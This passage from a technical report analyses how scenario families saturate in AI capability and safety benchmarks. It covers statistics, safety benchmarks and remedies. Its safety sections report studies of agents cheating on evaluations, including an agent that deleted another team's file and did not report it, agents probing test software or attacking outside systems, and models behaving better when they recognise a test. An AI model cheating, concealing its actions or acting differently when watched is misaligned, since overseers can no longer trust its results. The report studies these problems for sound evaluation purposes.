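| S05 | 10 | 70% | 50% | 0.76 | High |
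| S11 | 9 | 100% | 89% | 0.69 | Moderate |
| S02 | 8 | 63% | 25% | 0.39 | Moderate |
| S16 | 9 | 100% | 67% | 0.22 | Low |

S05 is the only one of the 21 scenarios in the high bin, yet its best agent fails three out of ten questions. S11 is as close to saturated as any scenario in the test, with every agent getting at least eight of the nine questions right, but its S is lower. This is because the term s(1 − s) shrinks as a score approaches 100%, so a gap of one question counts for more near the top. At exactly 100%, the estimated standard error is zero, although nine correct answers are far from proof that an agent never fails.

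Luck also affects S more on small families. If five models all have a 70% chance of getting each item right, S will be 0.7 or more on only about 21% of ten-item families, but on over 99% of 1,000-item benchmarks. On a small family, S will therefore usually fail to show that equally able models are equal.

A significance test has the opposite weakness. When two models score near 50%, the gap between them must reach about 44 points to be significant on ten items, and 4.4 points on 1,000 items. On most small families, the models will therefore look indistinguishable whether or not they differ. An evaluator who finds a flat family, one on which the models score alike, needs other evidence to learn why.

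### Too few items

The size of the family is the first thing to check, because a small family can look flat whatever the models can do. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, includes a formula for the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect. If exactly one of two systems is right on a fraction d of the n items, the gap must be about

3.42 × √(d/n)

for a test at the 1% significance level to detect it 80% of the time. With about 26 items per language and d = 25%, that is 34 points. Two systems that disagree on only 25% of items can't be more than 25 points apart, so no possible result would be enough. For this reason, *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems within a language.

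The formula is only approximate for so few items, but exact counting leads to a similar conclusion. If two equally able models disagree on m items, the chance that the same model is right on all of them is 2 × 0.5^m, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 6. Two models that both score 80% or more on a ten-item family can disagree on at most four items, so no pattern of answers could separate them at the usual 5% level.

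To argue that two models are equal, an evaluator needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each answered five of the ten S05 questions correctly. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −44 to +44 points, which includes Opus's 30-point lead on the whole test. For two models scoring around 90%, an interval of ±5 points would require about 280 items, or somewhat fewer if the models tend to fail the same ones.

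### Mastery

If models score near the top on a family with enough items, they may have mastered the task. How many items are enough depends on how rare a failure the evaluator cares about. A model that answers all nine questions in S11 correctly could still fail up to 28% of similar questions, using a 95% confidence limit. After 100 correct answers out of 100, the limit drops to 3%, which may still be too high for a safety test.

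An evaluator can also examine the remaining errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined leading models' errors on benchmarks that many researchers considered saturated. On most of these benchmarks, the majority of errors came from wrong labels or bad questions, although the share ranged from 0% to 93%. After the faulty items were removed or corrected, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. Those models are now old, but the method still applies. If all the remaining errors come from faults in the test, there is strong evidence that the models have mastered the family. If some are real mistakes on simple items, the models aren't yet reliable, even if their scores are too close to tell them apart.

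Models that have mastered a family may still differ in ability. If they all answer every item correctly, their results are identical, so no statistical method can rank them from those results alone. A simulation in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) raised the ability of the test-takers until a quarter of them had perfect scores. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from about 0.54 to 0.28 under both scoring models the paper compared.

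How models reach correct answers can still reveal a difference between them. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations selected items that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved. They gave an AI judge only correct solutions, from both those models and newer ones. The judge compared the solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well the newer models would do on harder items.

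Across 16 newer models, the mean squared error of these predictions was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every newer model was as able as the average earlier one. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. The method also badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025, which solved problems differently from the models used for calibration. Still, the results show that models that answer every item in a set correctly can differ in ability, and that the difference can be visible in their work.

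### Shared failure

The floor on a multiple-choice test is the guessing rate, which is about 25% with four options. When every model scores near the floor, the items may be too hard for current models. If so, the family will start to separate models as they improve.

All models may fail a family because its answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong in ImageNet-V2, an image recognition test, had incorrect labels. But in ImageNet-A, a set of images selected because a classifier failed on them, about 10% of labels were wrong, no more than in the original ImageNet. These figures may differ for language tasks, but they are a good reason to have an expert check the answer key before calling a floor family hard.

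Models can also fail a sound item that is within their ability. In the electrical-safety test by Yang and colleagues, the right answer to nearly all the items that every model missed was "insufficient info", which the models hardly ever chose. In the geochemistry test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview often ran out of steps before answering. An evaluator can test for such causes by changing the instructions or raising the step limit. If scores then rise sharply, the floor came partly from the test conditions.

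A family can also be flat in the middle of the scale, as S05 is, and the answers to individual items help explain why. If all the models solve the same half of the items and fail the other half, the family combines a saturated group of items with a floor group. If they solve different items, they may have different strengths that cancel out, or their answers may vary by chance from run to run.

However, items can be defective even when models fail different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that agents with the simulator missed some questions they had answered correctly without it, and that these questions differed between agents. They concluded that a fixed set of unsolvable questions couldn't explain these errors. That may be right, but a later check of the same test found 42 defective questions out of 200.

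## Does the same pattern appear in tests of safety and conduct?

When every model passes a family of safety scenarios, the scores can't be used to rank the models, but they may be what the developers wanted. For example, equal scores are hardly a problem if every model refuses to help someone make a nerve agent. It is harder to tell how much safety a perfect score demonstrates.

Safety scores can be uneven in the same way as capability scores. In 2026, two groups of researchers fitted IRT models to safety benchmarks and found that in some benchmarks, a few items separate models far better than the rest. Both groups studied single items and whole benchmarks, so the evidence about scenario families comes from a test of cheating by agents and a test of decisions about people.

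### A few strong items among many weak ones

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model separately to six benchmarks. In four of them (AIR-Bench 2024, Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests), models respond to harmful or adversarial prompts and a judge model rates the responses. The researchers counted a response as safe only if it received the highest rating.

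SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to making bioweapons. A correct answer on WMDP-Bio counts as unsafe, so a model that knows little biology looks safe.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Variation in discrimination | Chosen items needed | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
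| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |

The fourth column gives the standard deviation of the items' discrimination divided by its mean. On the first three benchmarks, most items separate models weakly and a few separate them sharply. The items on SimpleSafetyTests differ much less in how well they separate models.

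The last two columns come from an experiment that ranked ten models using only part of a benchmark. The researchers left these models out when they estimated the items' properties. A program then chose each item based on the model's previous answers. The fifth column shows how many items were needed for the ranking to reach a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on the full benchmark.

On AIR-Bench, six of the 5,694 items were enough to rank the models well. Strong items are only part of the reason, because 38 random items gave a correlation of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 from 38 chosen ones. The models differ so much on this benchmark that almost any modest sample of items ranks them well. On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones even when only 17 were used.

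On SafetyBench, the items chosen by the adaptive program did worse than random ones. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive program had reached only 0.82 with 3,000. A likely reason is that setting aside ten models left only 19 for estimating how well each of more than 11,000 items separates models. With so few models, many items will seem to separate them well by luck.

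*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how large this effect can be. The researchers split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. These figures rose to 68% and 76% when the researchers added statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates.

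Spagliardi and colleagues made similar assumptions, so luck should inflate their estimates less than the lowest of these figures suggests. Still, the evidence for a few strong items is better on AIR-Bench, with its 82 models, than on SafetyBench or WMDP-Bio. AIR-Bench sorts its items into 314 risk categories, but the study analyses the items one by one, so it is not known whether the strong ones cluster in a few categories.

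### How reliable are abilities near a perfect score?

On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models score above 95%, yet their estimated abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT can distinguish models that look almost equally safe. In their example, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can correspond to abilities nearly five units apart.

On 1,000 items, those scores correspond to 43 unsafe answers for one model and 1 for the other. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it was already visible in the counts. The order of the models in between is less certain, because items provide little information about a model that passes nearly all of them.

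To illustrate the effect, suppose a simplified benchmark has 1,000 identical items, each with a discrimination of 1.5. For each score, the table gives the best-fitting ability, relative to the items' difficulty, and its standard error.

| Unsafe answers | Score | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80.0% | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 43 | 95.7% | 2.07 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 3.06 | 0.21 |
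| 1 | 99.9% | 4.60 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 100% | no finite value | none |

Another unsafe answer would lower the estimate by 0.46 for the model with one unsafe answer, but by only 0.02 for the model with 43. The real items vary in difficulty and discrimination, so the numbers would differ, but the highest estimates would still depend on a handful of answers.

Every model in the study gets a finite estimate because the researchers assumed beforehand that abilities follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumption fits Anthropic Red Team badly. It implies that about 12% of models have an ability above 1.19, but 87% of the estimates are at or above that value. A gap of five units therefore can't mean five times the usual variation between models.

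The researchers give a formula for the standard error but no standard errors for these 67 models. If two equally safe models give five unsafe answers between them, all five will come from the same model about 6% of the time. Scores of 100% and 99.5% are therefore not reliably different, even if the models' estimated abilities are far apart.

Running the benchmark again would show whether the ranking of the top models is stable. The correlations in the item-selection experiment can't show this because they compare some of the recorded answers with the full set of those same answers.

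### Safety benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Five contain harmful requests, and a model generally passes by refusing. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering. The other two are TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and Health-ORSC, which the researchers class as a test of contextual harm.

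The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete results, they then looked for factors, underlying quantities that would explain why abilities on different benchmarks rise and fall together. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

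The evidence against a single safety ability is strong, but the third factor is less certain. When the researchers analysed the items directly, one standard criterion favoured two factors. The third factor also depends on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by searching the answers for particular strings of text, so it may partly reflect that scoring method.

The clearest result is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the benchmarks of harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. Each correlates negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests.

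An average over these benchmarks can reward indiscriminate refusal, depending on how it is weighted. A program that refused everything would pass almost every item on the five benchmarks of harmful requests and none on OR-Bench-Hard. If each of the six benchmarks counts equally, the program scores 83%, ahead of a careful model that scores 80% on every one. If each item counts equally, the program scores 67%, below the careful model's 80%, because OR-Bench-Hard holds 1,318 of the 4,050 items.

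Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. With 25 chosen items, the correlation between estimated and full rankings rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But with the score reversed, a model gains points for refusing harmless requests, so the average measures strictness more consistently but is a worse measure of good behaviour. Reporting separate scores for harmful and harmless requests avoids this problem.

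Choosing items carefully helped here too, though modestly. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, using about ten items chosen separately for each model gave estimates of the full score with 18% to 34% less error than using ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

The researchers also built a fixed 25-item test for each factor. The table shows how well each test reproduced the full ranking of the models they had held back.

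| Factor | Correlation with 25 chosen items | Correlation with 25 random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Only truthfulness shows a large advantage. If a few items carried nearly all the information about refusal, random samples of 25 items would do much worse than they do. The fitted models can also help auditors detect a model that deliberately underperforms.

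### What a clean family proves

Suppose a model has a probability p of failing on each run of a test, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

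| Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A model that completes 40 runs without a failure could still fail about one time in 14, and one that completes 3,000 could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses.

The limit is higher if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the 40 runs consist of eight scenarios repeated five times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. There are then only eight independent results, and the upper limit for new scenarios of the same kind is 31%.

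Missed failures also raise the upper limit on the true failure rate. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a monitoring model searched records of agents' work on cybersecurity tests for signs of cheating. AISI treats the detected rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, 40 apparently clean runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 9%.

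A model can also have a weak family even if it never fails in testing. If it completes 40 runs in each of 25 families without a failure, the 1,000 runs together put an upper limit of 0.3% on its average failure rate. But its failure rate could still be 7% in one family and zero in the other 24, because the average would be 0.28%.

The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. People who attack a model's safeguards look for requests that make it fail, so their success rate may be far above the limit.

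### Cheating by agents

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

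A model's average limits how concentrated its cheating can be, although it doesn't show which scenarios the model cheated in. Each of the 25 scenarios has equal weight, so cheating in every run of one scenario adds only 4 points to the average. The last column below is derived from this limit.

| Model | Average cheating rate | Fewest scenarios that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
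| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate could come from cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, or from rare cheating in all 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is 7.2 points higher, and two scenarios could produce that gap. A few scenarios could therefore account for all the differences among the models that cheat least.

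A few scenarios can't account for the difference between the top and the bottom of the table, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats across much of the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra are 62 points apart, so at least 16 scenarios must contribute to the gap, and at least eight are needed to account for half of it.

The averages don't show whether models cheat in the same scenarios, whether all of them stay honest in some scenarios, or whether one environment accounts for most of the failures. Faisal reports that Gray Swan releases its data by model and environment, which would allow a finer breakdown. The order of closely ranked models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1% with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

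Different models may cheat in different places. AISI found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat, but the methods varied widely and included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the test software for the answer. A suite that offers many chances for one kind of cheating and few for another will therefore favour some models. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

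How often a model cheats may not predict other kinds of conduct either. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to take control of an agent, even though the Gemini models cheat more than several models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Decisions about people

Models can respond similarly to a scenario family when asked one question about it and very differently when asked another. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* with 697 scenarios in six domains. Each scenario presents two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The researchers asked six models what should happen to the two people and, separately, what was likely to happen.

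The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model treated the two people differently. The figures combine the published rates for subgroups of scenarios, and the criminal justice figures are accurate to within about one percentage point.

| Model | Hiring: should | Hiring: likely | Criminal justice: should | Criminal justice: likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 97 | 0 | 95 |
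| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 74 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97 | 90 | 0 | 96 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 45 | 92 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Spread | 62 | 97 | 2 | 96 |

In criminal justice and customer service scenarios, the models differ widely when asked what is likely to happen but hardly differ when asked what should happen. When asked what should happen in customer service, no model treats people differently in more than about 1% of any subgroup of scenarios. Most of the models clearly take in the demographic details, so they don't give equal recommendations simply because they overlook them.

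Bhargava and colleagues treat equal treatment as the desired answer to the "should" question, though they acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the marginalised candidate. By their standard, five of the six models had no failures in the criminal justice family. With about a hundred scenarios, the upper limit on these models' rate of unequal treatment is around 3%, and it could be higher because one model generated all the scenarios.

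Much of the 62-point spread in hiring has causes other than differences in fairness. The hiring prompt requires the model to select one candidate, while the criminal justice prompt calls for an outcome for each person. In hiring, a model can treat the two applicants equally only by declining to choose, so the score partly measures how readily it disobeys the instruction to select one.

In the main experiment, the privileged candidate always came first. When the researchers also tested the reverse order, they found that all six models tended to favour whichever candidate came first. Averaged over both orders, the models preferred the marginalised candidate in hiring. An analyst who looked only at the original order could have wrongly concluded that they favoured privileged applicants.

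### Could a clean score mean that the model recognised the test?

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Its good results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, and the scenario families with the fewest failures might be the ones that look most like tests.

Models can raise their safety scores when instructed to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a prompt that described the situation as an evaluation and told them to be as cautious as possible. Applying this prompt to every item raised estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units. On an item with a discrimination of 1, that would raise a 50% chance of a safe answer to 84%. But the prompt told models both that they were being tested and that they should be cautious, so the result doesn't show what models do when they notice a test on their own.

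The experiment on demographic decisions offers a weaker hint. When Bhargava and colleagues gave the candidates names, which makes the scenarios more lifelike, the rate of equal treatment fell by about 6 points across both questions, with the largest drops in hiring and housing. This could be because the models were less likely to recognize the test, but the names themselves may also have affected their choices.

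Some researchers read what a model writes while it works for signs that it recognizes a test. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* compares how often Claude Opus 4 cheated on a coding task when it called the situation an evaluation and when it called it real use. This comparison can't show whether recognizing a test changes how often the model cheats, because a feature of the task that makes the model mention testing may also make it more likely to cheat. A better experiment would keep the task the same and change only the clues that it is a test.

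## What should be done with saturated families?

A family that every model passes adds nothing to a ranking, but it may cover work that people rely on models to do. An evaluator can keep it, remove it, make it harder, or choose items to suit each model, but each option loses some information.

| Option | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the family and report it separately | A check on whether later models get worse | Time and money on every new model |
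| Retire or replace it | An aggregate score that separates current models | Comparison with earlier scores |
| Write a harder version | The range of skills in the test | Differences between weaker models, which may all fail |
| Choose items to suit each model | The whole pool of items, at a low cost per model | A common set of questions and even coverage of families |

### Keeping the family as a separate check

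The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. One of them, CritPt v2, has 70 research-level physics problems. At its launch, seven leading models solved 30 of these in all five attempts. The index counts only the other 40, but Artificial Analysis still runs all 70 and lists the full test separately.

On the 40 harder problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models solved the other 30 every time, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Leaving out the easy problems therefore widens the gap from about 6 points to 11 without changing the ranking. But the 61% covers only problems selected for being hard, so it understates how much of the original test Opus can solve.

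With enough items, evaluators can also use the full set to detect when a later model fails problems that earlier models solved. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on a saturated family and its successor fails 5% of the time. With 100 items, an evaluator who treats four or more failures as a warning would catch the decline 74% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. With ten items, an evaluator who treats even one failure as a warning would catch the decline only 40% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time.

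A stricter scoring rule can sometimes make a saturated family useful for ranking again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, but all five scored 100% on a more lenient measure that gives a family credit for at least one success in four.

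The same five models no longer tied on the same questions when they had to succeed consistently across related prompts and repeated attempts. They averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

### Retiring or replacing it

Artificial Analysis revised its index repeatedly in 2026. In January, according to VentureBeat, it removed three widely cited benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. In June, it replaced the telecom family of the customer-service suite described earlier with a harder banking test, to "better separate frontier models". In September, it dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because it was saturated.

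These revisions make scores from different versions hard to compare. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the version that Artificial Analysis published in August, but 51 after two more revisions. A reader who missed the revisions might think the model had become much worse. In October, the company released version 5 of the index along with a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on a single scale.

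Replacing tests can also change the apparent gap between models. On version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The company classes Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer hadn't yet released the weights. Multiplying each test's weight by the difference between the two models' published scores shows where most of the 12-point gap comes from.

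| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 at most | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, 40 harder problems | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | 0.8 or less |
| Whole index | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 |

The announcement doesn't include Kimi's exact score on FrontierCode, but the best open-weight model scored 28% there. The four named tests, all introduced or upgraded in version 5, make up half of the weight and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. The two models are almost level on the other five tests combined, partly because Kimi has the highest score of any model on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

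Replacement can serve purposes other than making a test harder. For HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, the original makers cleaned and refined the questions with input from research communities, then split the set evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions.

The two leading models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 68% and 64% overall. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole gap comes from the knowledge half, where Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. The reasoning half doesn't separate these two models, but it isn't saturated, because both still fail more than a fifth of it. Dropping the reasoning half would double the gap to 8 points and remove a family that could separate better models later.

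Artificial Analysis's scores on HLE-Diamond also aren't comparable with its scores on the original exam. It used to run only the 2,158 text questions, but the new set includes 272 questions with images. A model that can't read images must still answer those questions from the text alone, so part of any gap between its two scores may come from the missing images.

### Writing harder versions

An evaluator who removes every saturated family may end up with a test of only a few skills. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by replacing each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests similar reasoning. The best models were scoring above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, although Akhtar and colleagues found that it still separated the top models.

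Some of the old tasks could be solved with little reasoning. Eight of the 23 had only two possible answers. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was always "triangle" when a certain command appeared three times. The answers to the new tasks are harder to guess, and the inputs are about six times as long on average.

The researchers revised each task until two reference models, both from Google's Gemini series, scored below 70% on it. Making a task longer wasn't always enough. For example, a reference model could still solve longer versions of expressions such as "(not True) or False" by writing a line of Python, so the researchers replaced some of the terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which the code couldn't evaluate.

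This method can turn a saturated family into a floor family. On four of the new tasks (Buggy Tables, Hyperbaton, Object Properties and Temporal Sequences), 11 of the 12 models tested scored below 10%, while o3-mini scored between 32% and 69%. These tasks separated o3-mini from the rest but barely distinguished the other 11 from one another. All 12 models are now old, and stronger models may well get clearly different scores on these tasks.

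Building a test around particular models also skews it toward their weaknesses. If the reference model hadn't used Python, the researchers might have kept the long expressions, and the task would have been easy for any model that used it. They also warn that comparing the reference models with others may be unfair.

### Giving weak families more influence

Kazemi and colleagues also changed how they combine the task scores. An ordinary average lets a model make up for a very weak family with a very strong one. They used a harmonic mean, which penalises uneven scores. For k families with scores x₁ to xₖ, it is

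H = k/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₖ)

Suppose Model A scores 90% and 10% on two families, and Model B scores 45% and 40%.

| Model | Family 1 | Family 2 | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50.0% | 18.0% |
| B | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 42.4% |

Model A wins on the ordinary mean but loses badly on the harmonic mean, because a low score has a large reciprocal, which dominates the sum in the denominator. A small improvement in a family's score x raises the harmonic mean in proportion to 1/x². For Model A, gaining a point on the weak family, where it scores 10, raises the harmonic mean (90/10)² = 81 times as much as gaining a point on the strong family, where it scores 90.

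The harmonic mean reduces the influence of saturated families without removing them. In the invented lopsided suite from the start of the report, two models tie at 98% on eight families, and on each of the other two, one model scores 90% and the other 40%. Their harmonic means are 96.3% and 76.0%, a gap of 20 points, compared with 10 points under the arithmetic mean.

However, a few floor families can dominate a harmonic mean instead of the saturated ones. A harmonic mean is also undefined if any score is zero, so Kazemi and colleagues add 1 to every percentage. DeepSeek R1 answered about 35% of all questions correctly, compared with 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its harmonic mean was lower, at 6.8 compared with 9.8.

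DeepSeek R1 scored zero on two of the 23 tasks, and those two account for 59% of the sum in the denominator of its harmonic mean. If it had answered ten of the 200 questions correctly on each of them, its harmonic mean would have doubled to 13.5, while its ordinary average would have risen by less than half a point. The result also depends on the constant added to every score. Adding 5 instead of 1 would put the two models almost level, at 18.2 and 18.1.

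A very low score may also have a cause other than weak reasoning. The researchers found that scores below chance mostly came from models that couldn't finish within their effective output length and never gave a readable answer. DeepSeek R1 was below chance on several tasks, including logic puzzles, where it scored 8.0%, compared with 15.4% for random guessing. A harmonic mean magnifies such failures, so it suits an evaluator who wants a model with no weak areas only if each family is large enough and someone has checked what caused its lowest scores.

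### Choosing items to suit each model

Items that are too easy for a strong model may still be useful for measuring a weak one. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, therefore keep all the items and give each model the ones that reveal most about it. Their method borrows from adaptive examinations, which choose each question according to a student's previous answers. It works as follows:

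1. Use the answers of existing models to estimate every item's difficulty b and discrimination a, then keep these values fixed.
2. Start the new model at a standard ability estimate and give it the item with the most information at that ability.
3. Mark the answer and re-estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far.
4. Find the unused item with the most information, a²P(1 − P), at the new estimate.
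5. Repeat until the model has answered a set number of items or the ability estimate is precise enough, then report the ability.

For example, suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5, and abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model gets it right, the estimate of its ability rises to about 0.5, so the next item has a difficulty near 0.5. Another right answer raises the estimate to about 0.9, and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.1. A strong model therefore soon stops getting easy items.

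Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models to estimate the items' properties on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training. To check whether the scores generalized beyond one benchmark, they used the models' rankings on that benchmark to predict their rankings on another benchmark of the same skill. They also measured how much scores jumped between successive points in training, relative to the overall change.

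The table compares three methods: accuracy on random items, IRT ability estimates from random items, and the full adaptive method. Lower numbers are better.

| Items | Ranking error: random | Random with IRT | Adaptive | Score jumps: random | Random with IRT | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
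| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability with IRT accounts for most of the improvement in ranking, while choosing items adaptively matters more for stability. With 500 items, the improvement in ranking nearly disappears, although adaptive selection still halves the jumps in scores. The method is therefore most useful when testing is expensive.

A comparison with metabench, an earlier project that also used IRT, supports the same division. Metabench produced a fixed short test for every model, averaging 143 items per benchmark. When both methods used the same number of items, metabench's ranking error was almost identical to the adaptive method's (8.7 compared with 8.6), but its scores fluctuated more than three times as much (17.9 compared with 5.5). A fixed test is simpler to run and gives every model the same questions, but many of them will be too easy or too hard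 for any given model.

Adaptive testing can also delay saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stayed roughly flat, while the adaptive method's estimate of its ability kept rising. The adaptive method used harder items, whereas the accuracy score was an average over easy and hard items. This works only if the benchmark still has hard items, so it can't help with a family on which the strongest models already answer everything correctly.

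The method may also test some families very little. An item's information rises with the square of its discrimination. Based on the mean discriminations Takayama and Shimizu found on MMLU, a typical high school government item gives about 145 times as much information as a high school mathematics item, if both have the best difficulty for the model. That ratio is rough, but an unrestricted program could select very few mathematics items. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of items from every family.

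### Ranking models and certifying a standard

People disagree about saturated families mainly because they use tests for two different purposes. Items that every model passes can't affect a ranking, so someone who wants to rank models should drop them to save money. But certifying that a model meets a standard requires keeping them, because the evidence is a long record of success. As explained earlier, it takes about 300 independent successes to show that a failure rate is below 1%.

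An evaluator sometimes needs to know more than how the models rank. Suppose 90% of a company's customer requests are routine and 10% are difficult.

| Model | Routine requests | Difficult requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 95.1% |
| B | 97% | 70% | 94.3% |

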